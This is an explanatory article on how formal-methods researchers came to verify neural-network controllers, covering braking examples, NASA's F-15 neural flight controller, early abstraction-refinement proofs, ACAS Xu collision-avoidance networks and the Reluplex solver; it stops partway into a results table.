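# How the formal methods community came to verify learned controllers

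## What is a learned controller, and what would it mean to verify one?

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify systems and prove that they meet their specifications. Its researchers built their tools for circuits, protocols and hand-written programs, and chip designers now use those tools routinely. During the 2010s, a growing number of these researchers turned to learned controllers. A learned controller is a component, often a neural network, that is trained rather than programmed to choose a system's actions.

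### A car that learns when to brake

A controller repeatedly takes in the state of a system and picks an action. In a car with automatic braking, the state might be the distance d to the obstacle ahead, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second. The action is how hard to brake, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The rule that assigns an action to each state is the policy.

An engineer can write a policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program instead finds one by trial and error, guided by a score called the reward. *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained a network to brake in simulation, among pedestrians whose behaviour was uncertain. *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset* (2019) describes a similar project, in which each practice run ended when the car had an accident, the car passed before the pedestrian stepped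 out, the pedestrian finished crossing, or the car stopped.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) writes it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R gives the reward for each action in each state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected total reward.

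That total is an average, so a high score doesn't rule out crashes. Suppose a policy loses 1,000 points for each crash. If it crashes once in 100,000 approaches, it loses an average of 0.01 points per approach. If it also brakes later and gains 0.02 points per approach for saving time, it outscores an otherwise equal policy that never crashes. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that optimising a reward gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller.

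A common form for the policy is a feedforward neural network, in which numbers pass through a series of layers without ever looping back. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as

z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

where W_i holds the weights, b_i the constants, and σ_i is the nonlinear function. The commonest choice for σ is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants. Two ReLU neurons are enough for a crude braking controller:

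f(d, v) = ReLU(30 − d) − ReLU(29 − d)

At 30 metres or more, both terms are zero and the car keeps its speed. At 29 metres or less, their difference is exactly 1, which means full braking. Between 30 and 29 metres, braking increases linearly as the distance shrinks. The speed v has no effect, which is a mistake, as we will see later. Real networks have thousands or millions of weights, but this one is small enough to check by hand.

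### What formal methods researchers do

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. A no typically comes with a counterexample, a concrete input or run that violates the property.

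The property comes from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes specifications for networks as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. A specification for the braking network could require that f(d, v) = 1 for every d from 0 to 20 and every v from 0 to 40. One for the whole car could require that d never reaches zero.

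Researchers use several techniques to answer such questions. Model checking automatically explores every possible execution of a model and either confirms that the specification holds or returns an execution that violates it. Theorem proving derives the property from axioms, often with a person supplying the main ideas and a program checking each step. Abstract interpretation runs a program on whole sets of inputs at once, using approximate sets that are guaranteed to include every real outcome. An SMT solver decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula over theories such as linear arithmetic. To check a network, a researcher has the solver search for an input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition. If none exists, the property holds.

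An AI planner takes a model and a goal and computes actions, or a whole policy, that will reach the goal. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, note that planning and reinforcement learning often use MDPs, as does probabilistic verification, so the fields already shared a type of model.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. Usage of these terms varies, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, though useless.

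The braking network shows how a sound method can be incomplete. For every d from 0 to 20, both neurons are positive, so f = (30 − d) − (29 − d) = 1. But a method that keeps only the range of each neuron's value can't prove that f = 1. The first value lies between 10 and 30 and the second between 9 and 29, so the method can conclude only that the output lies between −19 and 21, and it returns "unknown".

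### Why a test set leaves gaps

Suppose an engineer tests the controller at every centimetre up to 200 metres and every hundredth of a metre per second up to 40. That makes 80 million tests. Now add three neurons to the network by subtracting this term from its output:

1000 × [ReLU(d − 15.004) − 2 ReLU(d − 15.005) + ReLU(d − 15.006)]

The new term is zero everywhere except in a band two millimetres wide. In the middle of that band it equals 1 and cancels the braking completely. The tests at 15.00 and 15.01 metres give the same results as before, so all 80 million tests pass, but d = 15.005 is a counterexample.

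Training is unlikely to produce this exact spike. But Liu and colleagues point out that networks that do well on a large sample may still fail on new inputs or under deliberate attack, and that the input space is effectively infinite. A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, because the number of tests multiplies with each added input. Ten inputs at 100 values each make 10^20 combinations, which would take more than 3,000 years to test at a billion per second. A directed search for failures, called falsification in formal methods, finds bugs much faster than a grid does. But Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) stress in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that it gives no guarantee when it finds nothing.

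The network alone does not determine whether the spike would matter on the road. At 20 metres per second, the car crosses the band in a ten-thousandth of a second, and a lapse that brief has no effect. But if the controller updates only ten times a second and holds its command in between, a single reading inside the band makes the car lose two metres of braking.

### Three claims that go by the name "verified"

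The narrowest claim is that the network's output is acceptable for every input in a given set. This claim is about the network alone, in what engineers call open loop. Marzari and colleagues call such analysis step-wise and rate its tools as the most mature in the field. A common example is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's decision. The claim proved above, that f = 1 at short range, is also of this kind.

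This does not prove that the car is safe. Suppose full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. From speed v, the car then needs v²/16 metres to stop. At 30 metres per second that is about 56 metres, but the network only starts to brake 30 metres from the obstacle. The car hits the obstacle at about 20.5 metres per second, even though the network did what the proof guaranteed.

A claim about the closed loop covers the network together with the system it steers. Algebra shows that the toy car stops in time if it approaches from beyond 30 metres at less than about 21.7 metres per second. With half a second of delay between command and brake, it no longer stops in time even at 20 metres per second. So the claim depends on the model of the car as much as on the network. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) makes this dependence explicit for emergency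 braking, where a collision depends on the initial gaps, speeds, braking profiles and reaction times.

Kresse and colleagues call a controller certified safe up to a time horizon if a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach before then includes no unsafe state. The computed set is usually larger than the true one, so a controller that fails certification may still be safe. They give the example of a car that has not hit anything yet but is already going too fast to brake in time. Checking one step at a time misses this danger. Marzari and colleagues likewise warn that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still drift into an unsafe state as errors add up.

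Closed-loop results also exist for more realistic braking systems than the toy example. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) computes the sets of states from which an emergency braking system with an image-based controller is guaranteed to be safe. A generative network supplied the images, so the guarantee applies to a real camera only to the extent that the network's images match the camera's.

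The remaining claim is about actions at run time. A separate component checks each action before it takes effect and replaces the dangerous ones. A shield, for example, is such a component computed from a model and a specification. In the car, the rule could be to brake fully as soon as v²/16 plus a safety margin reaches d. If the car starts with enough room, and the sensors and the assumed deceleration are right, it never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the network outputs. This guarantee doesn't cover how well the controller drives in other respects.

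### Three kinds of result

Every result for the toy car so far is a proof that covers all cases in the model. Such a proof is impossible for some systems because they involve chance and failure is always possible. Suppose the road is icy on one approach in 20, an obstacle appears late on one in 1,000, the two are independent, and the car crashes only when both happen. The probability of a crash on any given approach is then 1 in 20,000.

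Probabilistic model checking computes figures like this from models far too large to work through by hand. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a Bluetooth protocol analysis with models of more than 10 billion states. If the model leaves some choices open, as an MDP does, the method can compute the worst case over all of them. The figure's accuracy depends on the probabilities in the model. If ice is twice as common as the engineer assumed, the true risk is double the computed figure.

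The third kind of result is an estimate from samples. Statistical model checking simulates many runs, counts how often the property holds, and gives a statistical guarantee of the estimate's accuracy. This is often easier than computing the probability, but it can miss rare events. If the true crash rate is 1 in 20,000, a batch of 10,000 simulated approaches has about a 61% chance of containing no crashes.

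The kind of result and the kind of claim vary independently. Among the tools that Marzari and colleagues list, some bound the probability that the network alone picks an unsafe action within a region of inputs, and others compute probabilities over whole trajectories. To know what "verified" means in a paper, a reader has to find out both what the claim covers and what sort of result backs it. Marzari and colleagues list as an open question whether guarantees should cover the policy, the closed loop, or a whole set of possible environments.

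### What a trained network lacks

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials was correct. According to Albarghouthi, Turing broke the program into single instructions, proved a lemma about each, and joined the lemmas into a proof of the whole. Proofs of programs still largely follow this pattern, and it works well when each instruction has a purpose a reader can identify.

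A feedforward network is in some respects a simpler program than Turing's. It has no loops, it always finishes, and every weight is open to inspection, but it lacks readable structure. In the two-neuron controller, anyone can see that 30 is the distance at which braking starts. A network with 10,000 weights trained on the same task may have no single number that plays this role. Seshia and colleagues contrast this with traditional verification, where the system is a C program or a circuit description and modelling it mainly means leaving out irrelevant details. With a trained network, it is hard to say which details are irrelevant.

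The written specification is often missing too. A factorial program can be checked against a mathematical definition, but nobody has such a definition for recognising a cat or a pedestrian, and Albarghouthi observes that this is why people use learning for these tasks. Researchers therefore prove partial properties, such as robustness or the avoidance of certain bad states, and Albarghouthi is among those who think choosing the right properties is harder than proving them. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of the learned part. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down and does not mention the network.

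But a specification for the whole system makes it harder to verify the system in pieces. Software verifiers handle large programs by splitting them into procedures, proving that each meets its own contract (what it may assume and what it must deliver), and combining the results. In a real car, the distance d might come from a second network that finds pedestrians in camera images. A contract for that network would have to define, in terms of pixels, what counts as a pedestrian. Without such a contract, an engineer can still prove things about the brakes, but only by assuming that d is right. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report by researchers in formal methods and robotics, notes that learned designs typically scale better than rule-based ones but are often less transparent and harder to verify.

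## Why did formal methods researchers turn to neural networks?

Aerospace engineers had to decide whether a neural network was safe to fly long before anyone could prove much about one. In the 1990s, NASA's Ames Research Center developed a neural flight controller for a modified F-15 fighter to keep a damaged aircraft under control. A conventional controller depends on a fixed description of how the aircraft responds to its rudder and other control surfaces, which becomes wrong when a surface jams or breaks. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, count at least ten aircraft that had suffered major control failures in the previous 30 years, with more than 1,100 deaths.

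### How NASA checked a network before flight

NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center needed a way to evaluate the controller before flying it. In *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, a study NASA funded through a student grant, Broderick (1997) extended the agency's standard software checks to cover neural networks. He did this because a network is created very differently from a conventional program.

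By 2002 the project had one network that was trained on the ground with wind tunnel data, after which engineers froze its weights, and another that kept learning in flight. The frozen network took inputs such as speed, altitude and rudder position, and returned 44 numbers describing the aircraft's aerodynamics. Mackall and colleagues list sample requirements for it. On data kept out of training, no error could exceed 15% and the average error had to stay below 5%. Engineers also had to shift the inputs slightly and watch the effect, for example by moving the angle of attack up to 2 degrees either way in quarter-degree steps. Software clamped each input to the range the training data covered, so a speed above Mach 1.6 counted as Mach 1.6.

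NASA called all this verification and validation, a term that covered tests, document reviews and even a check that the team included neural network experts, but did not imply proof. According to the guide, no standard methods existed, even for frozen networks. Tests at quarter-degree steps also leave the values between steps unchecked, as did the braking tests at every centimetre.

A later version of the controller learned in flight and added corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) reports that the design had a mathematical proof that its weights and tracking errors stay bounded. The engineers still prepared for a bad command, because the network ran on a single computer with no backup. Their main worry was a "hardover", in which a control surface swings rapidly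 to one side and stays there.

An early safeguard switched the network off whenever the aircraft left a preset envelope of speeds, angles and accelerations. In a simulated hardover in pitch, it triggered at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. So the engineers added a "floating limiter", which keeps a moving window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. The window drifts slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction reaches its edge. The limiter then slows the command to the drift rate and stops the network from learning. If this lasts longer than a tenth to a quarter of a second, depending on the axis, the conventional controller takes over. With the limiter, the same simulated failure peaked at about 2.3 g.

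To test the limiter, the team inserted a hardover at every half-second of a simulated manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If the load on any part of the airframe passed 80% of its design limit, they did not fly that test unless further runs cleared it. The limiter protects the aircraft whatever the network commands, so it belongs with the run-time claims of the previous section. But the engineers tuned its settings in a simulator instead of deriving them from a proof. Another drawback was that the pilot could not pull the stick back faster than the window drifted.

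Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, also working on the F-15 project, built a tool that puts a confidence interval around the learning network's output. When they simulated the failure of a canard (a small wing near the nose), the interval widened, then narrowed as the network adapted. They complained that researchers had studied adaptive control in depth for a decade while paying very little attention to validating it.

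### A proof about a robot arm

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), by Pulina and Tacchella of the University of Genoa, replaced sampling with a proof that covers every input. They presented the work at Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a leading formal methods conference, and believed it was the first formal verification of its kind.

Their network predicted where the hand of an industrial robot arm would end up along one axis, given the angles of its six joints. It had only three hidden neurons:

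ν(x) = c₁σ(y₁) + c₂σ(y₂) + c₃σ(y₃) + d

Here each y is a weighted sum of the six angles plus a constant, the c's and d are other trained constants, and σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. A simulator generated 141 training examples, all with the hand within 0.35 metres of the centre. The network's typical error on examples held out of training was 2.4 centimetres, and its worst was 12.3 centimetres. Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that the prediction stays between −0.35 and 0.35 for every allowed combination of angles.

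The curve σ makes verification difficult because no algorithm can decide all formulas that contain such functions. The researchers therefore covered it with boxes of width p. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so the curve rises by at most p/4 over that width, and a box of that height contains it. With p = 0.5, the box between inputs 0 and 0.5 runs from 0.5 up to 0.625, while the true curve ends at about 0.622. Each hidden neuron now returns an interval instead of a number. Multiplying and adding these intervals gives an output interval that always contains the true output. This leaves only linear constraints and logical choices between boxes, which the solver HySAT can handle. If no output interval extends past the bound, the real network is safe too.

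If the solver finds a violation, the boxes may have caused it, so the program runs the midpoint of the offending input intervals through the real network. If the real output also breaks the bound, the network is unsafe. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious, and the program divides p by 1.1 and tries again with smaller boxes.

Pulina and Tacchella started with p = 0.5 and tried a series of bounds:

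| Bound on the prediction | Result | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 m (intended) | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 s |
| ±0.450 m | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 s |
| ±0.550 m | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 s |
| ±0.575 m | safe | 11 | 6.16 s |
| ±0.600 m | safe | 1 | 0.79 s |
| ±0.650 m | safe | 1 | 0.80 s |

The tightest bound they could prove was 64% wider than the one they wanted. The search also found errors that had not appeared on the held-out examples. For one set of joint angles, the network predicted 0.484 metres where the simulator gave 0.17, an error more than twice the largest seen before.

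Even with three hidden neurons, the solver took much longer as precision increased. At the easy bound of 0.65 metres, it needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5 and 30 seconds with p = 0.05. With p = 0.005, it ran for about 27 hours.

Pulina and Tacchella also used the spurious counterexamples to repair the network. Such an input does not violate the bound on the real network, but they suspected that it marks a weak spot. They used the simulator to compute the correct output for one of these inputs, added the pair to the training data and trained again. The provable bound fell from 0.575 to 0.40 metres. For comparison, they trained ten networks with one randomly chosen extra example each, and the best bounds for these ranged from 0.47 to 0.60. After a second round, the repaired network's bound was 0.355, almost the intended value, while those of the random controls ranged from 0.40 to 0.56.

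Outside a laboratory there is often no simulator to supply the right answer, so in an automated version the program labelled each spurious counterexample with the network's own output. The provable bound fell to 0.45 metres. Pulina and Tacchella call the results of the manual repair strong evidence, but those results come from two rounds on one small problem, and the pair had no theory to explain them. In some cases, retraining with a single added example left the program unable to confirm a bound it had proved before.

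### Why little followed

Little work followed the paper for several years. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues including Pulina and Tacchella, sorts the literature into a table of 17 papers. Only three date from 2010 to 2015, two of them by Pulina and Tacchella. One is from 2016 and eleven are from 2017.

Scale is the most obvious reason. The early methods could handle networks with tens of neurons at most, while the networks that were making machine learning famous had millions of weights. Demand was weak as well. Pulina and Tacchella observed that industry mostly kept networks out of systems with strict safety requirements because nobody could give assurances about them. That left few safety-critical networks to verify. Machine learning and automated reasoning were also distant fields. Leofante and colleagues call them two AI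 communities that were "separated at birth".

Lindsey Kuper, a researcher at Intel, became interested for another reason. She had read a 2003 survey which concluded that neural networks did not fit the prevailing ways of developing and certifying software, and she looked for newer work to see whether that was still true. She writes in *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016) that the 2010 paper was the first relevant one she found in the software verification literature. She liked the method but found the property "kind of boring", since an engineer who needs the output to stay within a range can simply clamp it. The example also puzzled her, because the position of a robot's hand can be calculated from its joint angles by adding vectors, without any learning. And she could not see what "safe" would mean for a network that classifies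 images.

### Adversarial examples supply a property

The start of an answer to that last question came in 2013, when Christian Szegedy of Google and his colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had classified correctly, by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy later suggested that this happens because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a neuron reads 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the least favourable direction shifts the neuron's sum by 0.39, which may be enough to change the classifier's decision.

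For formal methods researchers, this discovery helped with the missing specification, because anyone can require that a picture keep its label under invisible changes. The requirement is local robustness, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give it a precise form. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ with

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

where the left side is the largest change to any single input. This is a precondition and a postcondition, exactly what a verifier takes. It is a modest property, since a network can be robust and wrong. But it applies to any classifier, and clamping the output does nothing to secure it.

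Testing also looked weak against deliberate attack. Machine learning researchers proposed ways to harden networks or detect doctored inputs, but Leofante and colleagues point out that these methods often failed to detect adversarial examples and lacked thorough evaluation. This gave researchers a reason to seek proofs that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input. According to the survey, the discovery of adversarial examples "refueled" a line of research that had begun in avionics.

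Meanwhile, deep reinforcement learning, which uses a deep network as the policy, made learned controllers far more prominent. DeepMind trained networks to play Atari games from the screen in 2013, and its Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. The effect on the first modern verifiers is harder to trace. Katz and colleagues mention game playing and self-driving cars in their introduction, but the controller they verified was not trained by reinforcement learning.

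### A collision table too large for its aircraft

That controller came from an airborne collision avoidance system. Large commercial aircraft carry an older system, TCAS, that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. Its planned successor is a family of systems called ACAS X, and the version for unmanned aircraft is ACAS Xu. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process in which sensors measure the state imperfectly. They then used dynamic programming, which computes the best action for every state of the model, to fill in a table of scores.

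For horizontal manoeuvres, the table distinguishes five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Seven variables describe the encounter:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading
- the speed of one's own aircraft
- the speed of the intruder
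- the time until the two are no longer vertically separated
- the previous advice

Julian, Lopez and colleagues report in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping states where the scores change smoothly shrank it by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, still filled more than 2 gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the practical target for existing avionics at under 120 megabytes. New hardware would have needed slow and expensive certification.

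So the team used supervised learning to train a network to imitate the table. With the usual squared error, the network reproduced the table's turning advice only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best advice often have nearly equal scores and a small error can swap them. The team then penalised errors more heavily when they lowered the score of the best advice or raised that of another option, and the figure rose to 90–94%. The resulting network took up 2.4 megabytes. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it had 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table. Julian and his co-authors attribute this to the network's smooth interpolation between the table's grid points.

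But the network was 50 times slower than looking up the table. With up to 30 aircraft nearby, the system might need hundreds of evaluations within a second. The team therefore trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five kinds of previous advice and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. At first these were less safe than an updated version of the table, with 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.47. Changes to the training data and targets brought the rate down to 1.45, and the networks ran slightly faster than the table.

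The engineers now had to find a way to certify the networks. Katz and colleagues note that earlier assurance methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but they consider this insufficient for a continuous network. Julian and colleagues, who built the networks, agree and add that no certified safety-critical avionics had used a neural network before.

### Why the prototype suited verifiers

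The limits of old aircraft computers had led to networks that were nearly ideal for verification research. Each had five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLU neurons, though Julian and colleagues describe layers of 45, so the versions differed a little. Earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden neurons, so 300 neurons was a large but conceivable step. ReLUs also helped because each consists of two straight pieces, so a solver can reason about them exactly instead of approximating a curve with boxes.

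The inputs were also physical quantities rather than pixels, so a requirement about an intruder straight ahead could be written as limits on distance, angle and speed. The five outputs were scores, and in the networks that Katz and colleagues checked, the lowest score determined the advisory. "Never advise clear of conflict when an intruder is directly ahead" therefore meant that, within those limits, the score for clear of conflict must never be the lowest. Other requirements ruled out strong turns when the aircraft were far apart vertically, or demanded a strong right turn when an intruder was close and approaching from the left. Kuper's objection does not apply to these requirements, because none of them is an output range that an engineer could enforce with a clamp.

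Counterexamples were easier to interpret with the table as a reference. When Reluplex, the SMT solver that Katz and colleagues built for ReLU networks, found an input that violated a requirement, they could see that the network disagreed with the table for that input. Simulations had already hinted at the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

### The people, the money and the meetings

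Two of the five Reluplex authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, worked in aeronautics at Stanford and had built the networks. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill, also at Stanford, came from verification. This collaboration probably mattered as much as the algorithm, because it gave the verification researchers a real controller and colleagues who knew what it should do. Intel supported the work with a grant, and the authors thanked Kuper and Neal Suchy of the Federal Aviation Administration in the acknowledgements. By 2018 Kuper was lead author on a paper that builds on Reluplex.

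Marta Kwiatkowska of the University of Oxford, long a leading figure in probabilistic model checking, began studying adversarial examples with Xiaowei Huang, Sen Wang and Min Wu. They presented their work at CAV in 2017, the same year as Reluplex. Their method replaces the infinitely many inputs around an image with a finite set and works through the network layer by layer. Leofante and colleagues mention an experiment on an image network with about 1.25 million parameters, far larger than the ACAS Xu networks. But Katz and colleagues object that the proof holds only if the finite set represents all the inputs it replaces.

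Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich came from program analysis. In 2018 it analyzed image classifiers using abstract interpretation, the general theory from which Pulina and Tacchella had derived their intervals. Their 2010 paper had already compared its repair method with earlier work by Vechev on correcting concurrent programs.

Public funding followed in 2017, when the US defence research agency DARPA launched Assured Autonomy, a programme on continuing assurance for physical systems with components that learn. In 2018, researchers began holding workshops on formal methods for such systems alongside the CAV conference, and a Symposium on AI Verification has run alongside it since 2024. Also in 2018, Leofante and colleagues called for a shared library of benchmarks, because most groups were still testing their tools on their own examples. A regular competition between verifiers later met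 part of that need.

The ACAS Xu networks became the common example. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, say they "spurred a significant body of research in the formal methods community", but that most of it studies the networks in open loop. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, still call them the most widely used reference. They compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables and found that the networks gave the same advice as the tables in 92–99% of the states where no turn is needed, but in only 57–70% of those where a manoeuvre is needed. Some of this gap may come from a difference between versions of the tables, since the five they used hold nearly 90 million states each and the prototype's table had 120 million in all. They also found a way to compress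 the tables without changing any advice, using a decision diagram that merges repeated patterns instead of a neural network.

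## How does a neural network verifier work?

A verifier takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a condition P on the output. It has to either prove that P(f(x)) holds for every x in X or return an x in X for which it fails. In the requirement about an intruder directly ahead, X is the set of such encounters, and P is the condition that "clear of conflict" does not get the best score.

Many tools first reduce the question to a single number. If P requires one score to stay above another, the verifier adds a final layer that subtracts the second score from the first to get g(x), then tries to show that the minimum of g over X is above zero. For local robustness, g is the correct label's score minus an incorrect label's score, and the verifier solves one such problem for each incorrect label.

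### Two cases for every neuron

The ReLU, max(0, z), makes verification difficult. A neuron is active when its input z is positive and inactive when z is negative. It is linear in both states, so fixing the state of every neuron makes the whole network a linear function. Finding a violation is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

A network of n neurons with two possible states each can produce 2^n combinations of states. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 10^90, far too many to check one by one.

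Many neurons keep the same state throughout X. These neurons are called stable, and only the unstable ones need two cases. In the braking network from the first section, both neurons are active for every distance from 0 to 20 metres, so there is only one case. A larger X usually means more unstable neurons.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues argued that finding a violating input is NP-complete. This means that a method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of effort. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can represent a clause:

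1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if any of the three q's is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up the values of the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution.

The published proof had a gap. A network's inputs are real numbers and could take values such as 0.5, so Katz and colleagues added neurons meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021) noticed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that these neurons let every value through. They replaced them with the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the proof differently. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is already NP-complete for networks with one layer, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

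So no verifier can be both exact and fast on every network, unless P = NP. The result does not show that the networks people actually train are hard to verify, since the ones in the proof have weights chosen to encode a puzzle. One might therefore hope that some ordinary feature of real networks makes the problem easy, and theorists have ruled out several candidates:

- **Imprecise weights.** Perhaps the hard networks depend on exact weights, so that a little random noise would make them easy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves otherwise under a standard assumption, but adds that this does not show typical trained networks to be hard.
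- **Few inputs.** A network with d inputs, n neurons per layer and k hidden layers has at most on the order of n^(kd) linear pieces, which a program can list. For an ACAS Xu network this gives about 10^51, fewer than 10^90 but still hopeless. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that in the worst case no method does much better than such a list, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.
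- **Narrow layers.** *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single input and four neurons per layer, if they can be deep. With one neuron per layer it is easy.

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that no counterexample exists may have to cover a huge number of cases.

### One small network, three methods

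Let x range from −1 to 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

The task is to prove that y is at most 1.5. The network computes the absolute value of x, so the true maximum of y is 1 and the property holds. A verifier has to prove this from the weights alone.

**Intervals.** Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property, because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent even though both depend on x. It allows h₁ = h₂ = 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

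**Linear bounds.** If a neuron's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and y ≤ 1, which proves the property. Each line is a loose bound on its own neuron, but it includes the neuron's dependence on x, which the intervals leave out.

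**Splitting** handles each sign of x separately. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. This proves the property too, and it is exact, but the verifier has to solve two problems instead of one.

Nearly all the tools below combine these ideas in some way.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a list of linear equations and, for each variable, a lower limit, an upper limit and a current value. These values always satisfy the equations but may break the limits. At each step the algorithm moves a variable back within its limits and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable can move to bring it back, the problem has no solution.

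Simplex cannot handle a ReLU because a ReLU is not a linear equation. Katz and colleagues therefore gave each neuron two variables, b for the ReLU's input and f for its output. Reluplex lets a pair violate f = max(0, b) and repairs it later, just as simplex does with variables that violate their bounds.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this with the same equations as the example above: b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. They ask for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5 and at most 1. Slightly simplified, the run goes like this:

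1. Every variable starts at 0. This is too low for y, so Reluplex sets y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals f₁ + f₂, so f₁ rises to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU is now broken, because f₁ is 0.5 and b₁ is 0. Reluplex raises b₁ to 0.5.
4. To keep b₁ = x, it raises x to 0.5.
5. To keep b₂ = −x, it lowers b₂ to −0.5. The second ReLU still holds, since f₂ is 0.

The result is x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, and Reluplex never had to split a neuron.

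To prove that y is at most 1.5 for x from −1 to 1, Reluplex would look for an x that takes y above 1.5. None exists, so repairs alone may repeat indefinitely. After repairing the same pair five times, the program splits that neuron into its two cases. If b₁ ≥ 0, then y = x, and if b₁ ≤ 0, then y = −x. Neither x nor −x can exceed 1, so the property holds.

Reluplex uses two further techniques to reduce the number of splits. First, it keeps using the equations to tighten the limits. When the lower limit of a neuron's b rises above 0, that neuron is active for the rest of the case and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. Second, when limits contradict each other, Reluplex works out which split caused the conflict and can undo several splits at once.

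### What Reluplex found in the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements. The times below are totals over the listed networks and leave out runs that timed out.

| Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
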